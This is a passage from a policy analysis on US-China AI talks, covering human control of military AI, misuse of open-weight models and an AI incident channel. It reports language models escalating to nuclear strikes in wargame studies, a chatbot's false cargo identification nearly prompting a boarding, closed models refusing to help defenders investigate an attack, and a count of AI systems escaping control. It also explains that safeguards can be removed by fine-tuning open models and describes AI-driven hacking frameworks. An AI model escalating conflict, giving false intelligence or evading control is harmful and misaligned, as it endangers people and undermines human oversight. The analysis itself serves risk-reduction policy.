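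The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends a response, although a president who has minutes to decide may depend on both. Kahl suggests adding a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications.

The second understanding comes from Shenzhen. Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi. He gave three versions in the interview, all quoted by AsiaOne. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The third covers only the launch of an operation: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

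As of 5 December, no known Chinese readout or White House text confirms any of these versions. Xinhua and EconoTimes report only general remarks by Xi about keeping AI under human control. The White House's fact sheet on relations with China dates from September, before the Shenzhen meeting. The understanding therefore rests on Bessent's account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

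Bessent probably didn't invent it. His speech on 10 November had already listed human judgement in command among the aims for Shenzhen, and Xi's published remarks are consistent with it. But the presidents may have agreed on a general principle that Bessent then made more specific. Beijing may also accept the principle without wanting to publish a commitment that binds its armed forces.

American officials can find out whether China also thinks there is an agreement by asking their Chinese counterparts to confirm one sentence stating it in English and Chinese. If the Chinese side won't confirm it, Washington should stop calling it an agreement, because a promise that only one government believes was made could make a later crisis worse.

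### "Major", "involved" and "operation"

Even a confirmed version of Bessent's last sentence would leave a great deal open.

A limit on **major** operations would leave out most small encounters, which is where crises often start and where a machine is most likely to act before anyone senior knows about it. Invading an island is a major operation, but shooting down one drone or boarding one cargo ship probably isn't.

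A commander could order an operation that releases several hundred drones, each of which then selects its own targets, and the operation would comply because a human was involved in the launch. Defensive fire may not count as an "operation" at all, because nobody launches it in the ordinary sense. The word also doesn't clearly cover cyberattacks or the intelligence work that comes before a strike.

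**Involved.** Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, who also replied to Sisson, distinguishes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a person's approval before acting. With a human "on the loop", it acts under the supervision of someone who can intervene. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without approval or supervision. The first two arguably involve a human, but Sun warns that in many such systems the person gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

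Research on ordinary office software suggests that overreliance on AI is a serious problem. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Unlike the participants, officers deciding on a strike have training and face grave consequences for a mistake, but they also usually have less time.

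Bessent's first version, which covers "any military decisions", avoids the problem with "major" but is too broad. Armed forces use software for many small decisions about fuel and spare parts, and neither government is likely to put a person in charge of each one. A more useful sentence would specify which acts need approval and what the approving person must be able to do. It might require that any use of force against the other country's ships, aircraft or territory be approved in advance by an officer who can see the evidence, has time to question it and can refuse.

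### What either side could verify

Verification is hard because a drone looks the same whether or not a person approved its attack. Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in which AI software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, may sit in civilian as well as military networks, and an observer can hardly tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that doesn't. An inspection thorough enough to settle the question would reveal how the system works and perhaps how to defeat it.

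Some things are easier to check. Each government can read the other's published doctrine and see whether it has changed. The United States could cite Directive 3000.09, say which office enforces it, and ask which Chinese military regulation serves the same purpose. If one side announces a drone exercise in advance, the other can see that it took place. After an accident, the owner could share records showing who approved what, though the other side would have to trust that they were genuine.

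None of these methods would show whether a human had approved a particular strike in wartime. The Lima commitment cannot be verified either, since no foreign government can inspect how a president decides to use nuclear weapons.

### How an error becomes a crisis

Sisson's study offers a model of how military AI could start a crisis between states. It has four phases.

1. **Initiation.** Something goes wrong technically, or a government uses an AI system in a provocative or dangerous way, perhaps without knowing it.
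2. **Action.** The system does something that another state can observe, such as firing, jamming or crossing a border.
3. **Effect.** The action kills people, or damages infrastructure, military equipment or the environment.
4. **Response.** The harmed state repairs the damage, fights the forces it holds responsible, or retaliates.

The response can start the sequence again. If the harmed state also uses AI systems, those systems can also fail or provoke the other side, and the crisis can keep escalating.

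The study distinguishes three kinds of technical failure at the first phase: errors that engineers can identify, errors that they can't, and signals distorted by natural conditions. It also lists four ways a government's use of these systems can start a crisis. The use may be disruptive or destructive, and each kind may be either intentional or accidental and unauthorised. The other state at first sees only the action and its effect, so it has to infer the cause, and its response depends on that inference.

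Sisson, a Brookings researcher, also considers which crises governments should try to prevent first. They could rank crises by risk, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of the harm, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could instead count the foreseeable ways each type of system could cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sisson doesn't claim any method is better than the others.

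Sun prefers to start with systems near deployment while watching for immature ones that develop suddenly. This is sensible when time is limited, and it avoids a long argument over probabilities that neither side can calculate. Officials can at least discuss systems that both countries have shown in public.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported a real case that can be compared with the model. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The false report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

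American forces prepared to intercept the vessel, according to a CNN report excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report. An analyst at a special operations command had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the material on board. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

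A newsletter's retelling, *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), adds that the analyst used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. If this is correct, officers would have seen the familiar layout of a checked product, with no sign of how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

CNN's sources for the story were anonymous, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't say what the ship was carrying or where it was going. US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment. The claim that the episode almost started a war is one source's opinion. If the boarding had gone ahead, China might have protested and demanded compensation.

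In Sisson's terms, the chatbot's error was the initiation. The preparations brought the episode close to the action phase, but officials stopped it before there was any effect for China to respond to. However, the model describes actions by military equipment that contains AI. In this case, people controlled all of the equipment, which was ordinary, and the AI only supplied a false belief. The model would need to include that route from error to crisis.

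The episode also shows the weakness of the Shenzhen understanding. A human analyst wrote the report, human commanders planned the boarding, and human troops would have carried it out, so the operation would have complied with every version of Bessent's sentence. A person prevented the boarding by checking the evidence, which the understanding doesn't require.

This is also a problem for Sun's proposals. Sun would require strict human control over nuclear command and the identification of lethal targets, but would let some intelligence and logistics systems gradually become more independent if they don't directly trigger lethal consequences. The analyst's chatbot would have seemed to fit the second group. Sun does ask for such systems to be reliable and traceable afterwards, and a label showing that AI had produced the cargo identification might have prompted an earlier check.

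CNN published the story on 18 September, the day before the New York talks began. Neither government has said whether the delegations discussed the incident. It would be a good case for the next session, because the Americans could present it as their own failure and explain what they changed. They may not want to, since it would confirm to Beijing that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake.

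### Language models in crisis games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta behave when they make the decisions themselves. In each run, eight copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing actions from a list that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three starting situations ten times per model.

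All five models tended to escalate, often at moments that were hard to predict. With GPT-3.5, the average escalation score rose from about 10 to about 26 even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training took the most violent actions.

Newer models have not been reliably less aggressive. For *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give in, even when losing.

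We can't infer from these figures how often governments would use nuclear weapons. Each model played a head of state without generals who might object or allies to consult, and nobody would die if it chose badly. The researcher decided which moves were available and described the stakes, and small changes to such instructions can alter a model's choices. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate a rate for any one situation. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

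In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and 214 national security experts responded to an invented crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on many broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive and responded differently to changes in the scenario. The experts were playing a game, so the comparison doesn't show what a government would do in a real crisis.

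The experiments are more relevant to advice than to command. No government has said it will let a language model decide whether to go to war, but staff already use such models to summarise intelligence and draft options. If those options are skewed towards force, a president could be fully in control and still choose from a bad list. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, says that relying too much on AI in military decisions can also lead to unintended fighting and leave less time for diplomacy.

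Specialists from the two countries could run the same crisis game on public models and compare the results. Each side would learn how the models' advice changes with the language or the instructions, without having to reveal a war plan.

### Where the two countries stand in wider talks

Governments have discussed responsible military AI at three international summits, known as REAIM. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its modest call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its 20 principles, and that both the United States and China declined.

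The Dutch foreign ministry also launched a global expert commission, GC REAIM, at the first summit. The commission's *Responsible By Design* (2025) provides guidance for governments.

In 2023 Washington introduced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) urged the State Department to build on it by sharing ways to ensure that AI-enabled weapons perform as designed, and to look for ways to work with China on shared security risks. Beijing is unlikely to join a declaration that its main rival wrote, but it might be more willing to accept the same practices in a bilateral paper that doesn't mention the declaration.

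The UN talks on autonomous weapons are held in Geneva under a treaty on conventional weapons. They work by consensus, so either China or the United States can block a result. China says it supports a legal ban on the weapons it defines as unacceptable, but in 2018 it made clear that it wanted to ban their use, not their development. The United States has long argued that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty.

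Votes in the UN General Assembly show that the American position has hardened. In December 2023 the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, while China abstained. In November 2025 the United States was one of only five countries to vote against a similar resolution in committee. So neither country is likely to accept limits from a wider forum soon, which makes direct talks between them more useful.

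### Why neither military wants limits

The US and Chinese militaries are both building AI into equipment they expect to need against each other. US officials told CNN that the country must not fall behind in case it has to fight China. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to speed up military AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to a report quoted on Slashdot.

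The Pentagon has also resisted limits from its own suppliers. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon won't accept such limits from an American company, it is unlikely to accept stricter ones from Beijing.

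China's definition exempts nearly every weapon its forces are likely to want, although its public position sounds more favourable to regulation. A Chinese commentary in China-US Focus describes military AI as a powerful means of improving combat effectiveness and, in the same passage, calls for dialogue to prevent loss of control. These aims conflict only when a safety rule would slow a system down or make it less useful in war.

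Mistrust makes the problem worse. Xiao describes it as a security dilemma, in which each country arms for its own safety and so makes the other feel less safe. Chinese and American officers could then each suspect that the other country's proposal for human approval was meant to slow their own weapons down.

### What a statement can do without verification

Supporters of political statements reply that a commitment can be useful even if nobody can verify compliance. Each government may have its own reasons to comply, since no president wants to lose control over a war. A public commitment also gives officers and engineers something to cite when a superior asks them to remove a human check. Governments can also use a statement to tell each other which acts would be especially alarming. Sun hopes agreed red lines could work like taboos, which influence governments even without inspectors.

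The main risk of a pledge of human control is false confidence. If Chinese commanders believe a human approves every American attack, they will be more likely to see an accidental strike as deliberate. The pledge should therefore come with an agreed way to explain a failure of that control.

Kahl proposes several steps that need little or no verification. Four of them would suit an early session:

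- **A list of failures.** The two sides would agree on categories of military AI failure and on the difference between accidental and intentional disruption.
- **Principles for testing.** They would exchange the methods they use to test AI in weapons, intelligence and command systems, in the form of documents and not code.
- **Notice of exercises.** Each would tell the other about peacetime exercises with drone swarms or other autonomous systems, and share safety lessons afterwards.
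- **Human approval in routine encounters.** When their ships or aircraft meet in peacetime, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons.

The last of these is the best candidate for a follow-up to Shenzhen. It applies to small encounters as well as major operations and specifies what the human must do. It could build on the two countries' existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Neither side would have to give up a weapon or reveal how it would fight a war. Verification would still be difficult, but a violation would be easier to see than one inside a command centre because the other side's crew would be there.

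Kahl also wants both governments to protect their official communications from AI forgery. They would promise not to imitate each other's leaders or officers and agree on a way to confirm that a message is real. This protection matters most for military hotlines, which are useful only if the person who answers believes the caller.

All of this requires people who can speak for the armed forces. Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding, but a treasury secretary can't change how the Pentagon approves weapons, and He Lifeng's economic team has no authority over the Chinese military. The economic officials could keep the subject on the agenda and ask the defence ministries to send specialists to a separate working group. If either ministry declines, the two sides can still discuss principles, but they can't settle how a commander would apply them.

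## Preparing the talks on misuse of open-weight models

The economic officials who run the AI dialogue have more influence over this topic than over weapons, because most of the useful steps involve companies. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an American proposal to limit the release of such models would mainly restrict Chinese companies, whatever its purpose.

### Why a developer can't take a model back

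The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers and handles customers' requests there. The developer can refuse a request, search the traffic for signs of crime, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from public use in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive cybersecurity and biology requests, on 9 June, three days before the order. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable.

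The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it. They keep their copies, and if they run the model on their own computers, the developer never sees what they ask.

They can also weaken the safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this training only adjusts some of the numbers that make up the model. Someone who has those numbers can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it mostly stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than building the model, and the model keeps its knowledge. A closed developer may also put a separate filter in front of its model, but a person running a downloaded model can leave such a filter out. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, concludes that openly releasing a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

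Withdrawing a hacking tool late achieves little, as two cases show. Both tools are frameworks, software that lets an AI model run hacking programs, receive the results and decide what to try next. ARTEX, a Chinese-made open-source framework that companies can use to test their own defences, disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. The Chinese security firm ThreatBook discontinued the other framework, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

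### What open models are good for

Honest users also benefit because nobody can recall an open model. A decision in Washington cut off Fable's customers, but a hospital or foreign government that runs a downloaded model doesn't face that risk. It also doesn't have to send its data to another company.

Open models are also much cheaper to run, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can adapt them to their needs and collaborate on them more easily. Researchers can examine an open model's internals and repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company may change or retire a closed model at any time.

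The value of open-weight models for defence is more disputed. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after closed models refused to help, and the American company Cisco has released open-weight models that look for flaws in code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a sceptic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

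Papadatos is probably right about the near future. The chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. But Hugging Face's problem was refusals, not speed. American companies can prevent such refusals by giving approved defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Chinese banks are excluded from that programme, so open models are among the few strong ones they can use.

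### The evidence on cyberattacks

In November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), about attackers who use AI agents, which Martin (2026) describes in detail in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had seen a rise in these attacks since September and attributed their low cost largely to widely available frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models through APIs, the connections that let other software use them. The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.

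It also said that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attackers had exploited no new kinds of weakness and their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The framework attracting the most attention was ARTEX, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. For now the frameworks generate so much traffic that defenders can easily detect them.

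Companies in Japan reported 2,094 data breaches between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous financial year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). They reported 830 of these in the first 16 days of October. The article says that AI probably played a part in many of the breaches, but the regulator's figures don't record the methods used. The figures may also count some attacks several times, because a break-in at one cloud provider can affect many companies. News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* describes concern that hackers used Chinese-developed AI, but this is only a suspicion.

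On 5 December the American government issued its own warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It says that attackers using AI have targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It tells organisations how to recognise ARTEX but does not name an underlying model. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the attackers or announce any arrests. The FBI had said earlier that both criminals and state-sponsored groups used ARTEX, so some of these attacks may not belong under "non-state actors".

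None of this evidence shows what share of the attacks depended on open-weight models. The share will be hard to measure, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. A closed-model company can search its logs, as OpenAI did to find the Australian break-in. Company reports will therefore tend to miss misuse of open models. Investigators could also overestimate this misuse if they find ARTEX on a victim's network and assume that the model behind it was also open and Chinese, when the attacker had bought stolen access to an American one.

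The Wall Street Journal's report in May used the phrase "open-source tools", which fits this evidence better than "open-weight models". Officials should decide which they mean, because limits on the release of models wouldn't remove frameworks that work just as well with a closed model.

### The evidence on biological risk

No well-documented public case exists of a group using an open-weight model to make a biological weapon. People worry that a future model could guide someone without expert training through making one. Edelman, the MIT researcher who takes part in the unofficial talks, said on the Brookings podcast that Chinese participants were among those who had raised biological terrorism by "rogue actors". He wasn't sure whether Trump and Xi could discuss anything so sensitive.

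A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, so the authorities have more chances to intervene than they do with a hacker. But the harm could be much greater, and there is no equivalent of a software update to protect a population. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because such an attack would be rare even if the danger were real. This autumn's cyberattacks aren't strong evidence about biology either, and an American delegation that treats them as proof of a biological threat will lose the argument.

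### How far open models trail closed ones

The most recent estimate is that the top open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. The research group Epoch AI published this estimate on 16 October 2026 and lists it in *Open-weight models*. Epoch combines test results into a single cyber index and works out when the best closed models reached the score of the top open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the summer, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

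Epoch uses the same approach for general ability. In May it put the average gap since January at four months, or eight points on its main index. Any single comparison is uncertain, though. In Epoch's published data, the open model Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. But Kimi's true score could plausibly be between 148 and 159, and Gemini's between 151 and 161, so the two models may be equally good.

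The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, estimated a longer lag, finding in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. For planning, six to seven months is a reasonable central estimate for cyber capabilities, but a cautious official would prepare for four.

### American tests and Chinese answers

CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese open models with similar results. In its November 2025 evaluation, it called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but found it behind the leading American models. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, though it also trailed the leading American models. Chinese developers don't always accept such rankings. DeepSeek's own technical report rates V4 Pro higher than CAISI does, according to The Decoder's *China is falling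 behind in the AI race*.

The American government has also used the tests to promote American AI. When CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced the 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". Chinese companies therefore have a strong reason not to volunteer their next models for testing.

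Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai objects to the principle, and wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into American systems of risk assessment or technology review. *China-US launch AI dialogue* explains that Cai does favour exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports if both sides contribute. Chinese bodies have made technical accusations of their own, including the national vulnerability database's report of a backdoor in Claude.

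A more useful precedent dates from July 2026. Moonshot put its Kimi K3 model online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before the weights were released, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. Eleven days is a short time for testing, but Moonshot could still have held back the weights if the result had been alarming.

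### Why this is the most lopsided topic

American policy favours open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says they have "geostrategic value" and promises "a supportive environment" for them. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the United States doesn't restrict its own open models, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for frontier models doesn't yet cover them. If the United States asked China to limit its open models, it would be asking for something it doesn't do at home.

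Limits on open-weight releases would hurt China more than the United States. Almost all Chinese models are open, and Chinese companies rely on free downloads to get their technology built into other countries' systems. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict releases as a way of holding back its industry. The American worry about open Chinese models is also reasonable, because limiting access to Mythos will achieve little if an equally capable Chinese model is free to download.

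Geopolitechs quotes Bessent as wanting to make sure that non-state actors "don't get ahold of these models", which makes the conflict harder to avoid. Developers of closed models can pursue that aim through good security and careful choice of customers, but the only certain way to keep an open-weight model from criminals is not to release it. Taken literally, his aim therefore requires limits on release, even if he was thinking only of Mythos.

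Cai warns that security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange as threats, but also lists cyberattacks, fraud and the protection of critical infrastructure as good subjects for cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander take a similar position from the American side. They would discuss how to secure open models but not whether to restrict them. Nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that survive retraining, and they think the two countries should work on this together.

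Their advice is the best starting point because Beijing might accept it. But it won't achieve Bessent's aim unless that research succeeds, and American officials should say so when they describe the talks at home. China may still restrict some models for its own reasons, as its authorities were discussing in the summer. A public American demand could make that harder, because restricting them would then look like a concession.

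### What the two sides could agree on

Each country could test its own open models before releasing the weights. This would take specialists' time and delay the release slightly. Besides running the ordinary tests that the technical talks would cover, testers should retrain a copy of the model to stop refusing harmful requests and test that too, since attackers can do the same. How much this helps depends on whether anyone is willing to postpone a release after a bad result. Even if nobody is, the tests give defenders some warning.

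**Shared threat reports** would require little from either government. The FBI's December notice, which officials in Beijing can already read, lists suspicious internet addresses and file names. Private reports could add to this, for example with what Chinese investigators know about the people who distribute ARTEX. But this information goes out of date quickly, and the FBI warns that an address used by an attacker may later belong to someone innocent. Intelligence agencies will also withhold anything that would reveal how they watch hackers or expose the hackers who work for them.

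**Action against named criminal groups** depends on identifying them, and the FBI has not published any names in this case. If the two sides can identify a group, each can arrest suspects and seize servers on its own territory. This is politically difficult for a government that finds the hackers useful, as the two countries know from their 2015 cyber agreement. A successful case would stop one group but have little effect on the others.

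**Screening by cloud companies.** The largest open models need more computing power than most criminals own, so some criminals will rent it. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and cut off those who attack others. Honest customers would lose some privacy, and Beijing may object, given that Cai's warning covers cloud services. The benefit would also shrink as small models improve. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

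**Screening by gene-synthesis companies**, which make DNA to order, is more promising. They can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening adds a modest cost to each order and works whichever AI model the customer used, if any. One careless supplier is enough to defeat it, so the United States and China, both large producers, have good reason to adopt the same minimum checks.

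**Faster repair of software flaws** would do the most against cyberattacks. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly every attack it has seen. AI is speeding up repairs. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of Linux, an operating system widely used on servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

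But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox web browser that had been published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about 1,000 dollars each. Software makers therefore need to deliver a fix almost as soon as its code becomes public, and rushing it risks breaking something.

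The two governments should share fixes for security flaws, but not flaws that remain unfixed. Both use secret flaws for spying, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. American officials would assume that any unfixed flaw they shared would reach Chinese intelligence.

If officials have time for only two of these measures, faster repair and gene-synthesis screening are the best choices. Neither requires the two governments to agree about open models.

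### A dangerous ability spreads: December 2026 to July 2027

On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If both models are closed, as the strongest ones usually are, and open models take six to seven months to catch up, anyone could download a model with the same hacking ability in June or July 2027. The date would be April with a four-month lag and August with an eight-month lag.

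| Period | What the United States can do | What China can do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Tell Beijing that the ability exists, without explaining how to reproduce it; ask developers to limit it to approved defenders | Choose an office to receive the warning; alert banks and power companies |
| January to March 2027 | Have the approved defenders find and repair flaws in widely used software | Install the public repairs; search Chinese-made software with the best models available |
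| April and May 2027 | Test new American open models before release | Test new Chinese open models before release, and consider delaying any that have the ability |
| June and July 2027 | Assume that criminals have it; share signs of new attacks | Do the same |

Each country controls a different part of this schedule. American companies have the ability first, so they largely determine how soon defenders can start. Chinese developers will probably determine when models with that ability become free to download. Banks in both countries run much of the same software, so American repairs to Linux protect Chinese banks too. Washington can therefore help without giving China access to the models, though these repairs would not cover software made and used only in China.

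Washington would give up almost nothing by giving the warning in December, since the NCSC has already published the test result. The possible delay in the spring would be harder to arrange. Two extra months would lengthen the period for repairs by about a third, but a delay by one company achieves nothing if a competitor releases a similar model the next week. Only the Chinese government could make all the country's developers wait, and it would want to know whether Washington would ask the same of American companies that publish open models.

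An earlier case suggests that defenders may waste the time before open models catch up. In April 2026, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured, and the institute described the lag before open models catch up as preparation time. A lag of six to seven months from April ends in October or November, when the NCSC, the FBI and the Japanese regulator were all recording more attacks. The timing doesn't prove that open models had reached the level of Mythos, because the attackers the NCSC described were using old weaknesses, for which weaker models were good enough. The two governments should therefore begin their repairs with the flaws that organisations know about but haven't fixed.

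## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. If one government wants to warn the other about a dangerous new AI ability, or ask about a strange intrusion, someone has to be there to receive the message. The two governments have published very little about how the channel will work.

### What the governments have agreed

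Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng on 20 September, during the talks in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. Bessent presented the channel as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. Xinhua's account of the talks listed AI as a subject but did not mention the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

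It accepted within a week. After the Washington summit, each government published one sentence on the subject, and Xinhua reported the news in an urgent bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides had agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, no longer limited to national security events. They may have wanted a broader channel, or they may have failed to agree on where to draw the line. Wang Zhiyuan's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) supports the second explanation. Wang wrote that the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that Beijing did not want a threshold that one side could define alone.

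EconoTimes noted that, as of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Neither government had described what an alert would contain. No known official text has covered these points since.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the channel has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI industry. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes two rivals less likely to misread each other. It is fair to judge the channel by whether it does this. The two governments will have to decide whether an alert about a military AI system falls under this channel or their separate memorandum on military crisis communication.

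### Whether the channel is already running

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, welcomed the agreement in Lu's report for Chinese state television, published on 5 October. He added that, as he understood it, the channel had already started operating.

The official record, however, suggests that the channel had not yet been set up. In their September texts, both governments agreed "to establish" one. Xinhua's report of Guo Jiakun's remarks about the dialogue on 28 September contains nothing about a working channel. On 10 November, five weeks after Rudd's remark appeared, Bessent was still describing a channel that the two countries planned to set up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. On 18 November, Al-Sayed (2026) also treated the channel as not yet established in *Can the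 United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Rudd may have heard about informal contact between Bessent's staff and He Lifeng's, which could be used to pass on a warning. But neither government has confirmed a working channel, so as of 5 December an official should assume that an urgent alert would have to go through ordinary diplomatic contacts.

### Which incidents count

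Christopher LaRoche, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche worries that one side could therefore misread a technical event as an attack.

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In September 1971 they signed an agreement that required each to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" matters most because it means the duty to notify begins before anyone knows the cause. The threshold also depends on how dangerous the event might look to the other side, not only on how much damage it has done.

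An AI version could require notice whenever an AI system from one country may have entered or disrupted a system in the other in a way that could look like an attack. A break-in at a Chinese ministry by an American company's test agents would qualify even if they took nothing, but a chatbot giving bad medical advice in Ohio would not. The false intelligence report about the Chinese ship would be a hard case, because the AI did not enter or disrupt any Chinese system and officials caught the mistake. Neither government is likely to promise to report errors of that kind.

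A low threshold would produce too many messages. Wang cites the British organisation CLTR, which counted 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Most of these would have no connection with the other country, but an office that received even a tenth of them would struggle to spot the one that mattered. A high threshold would produce too few messages, and officials who use a channel once in five years will be out of practice.

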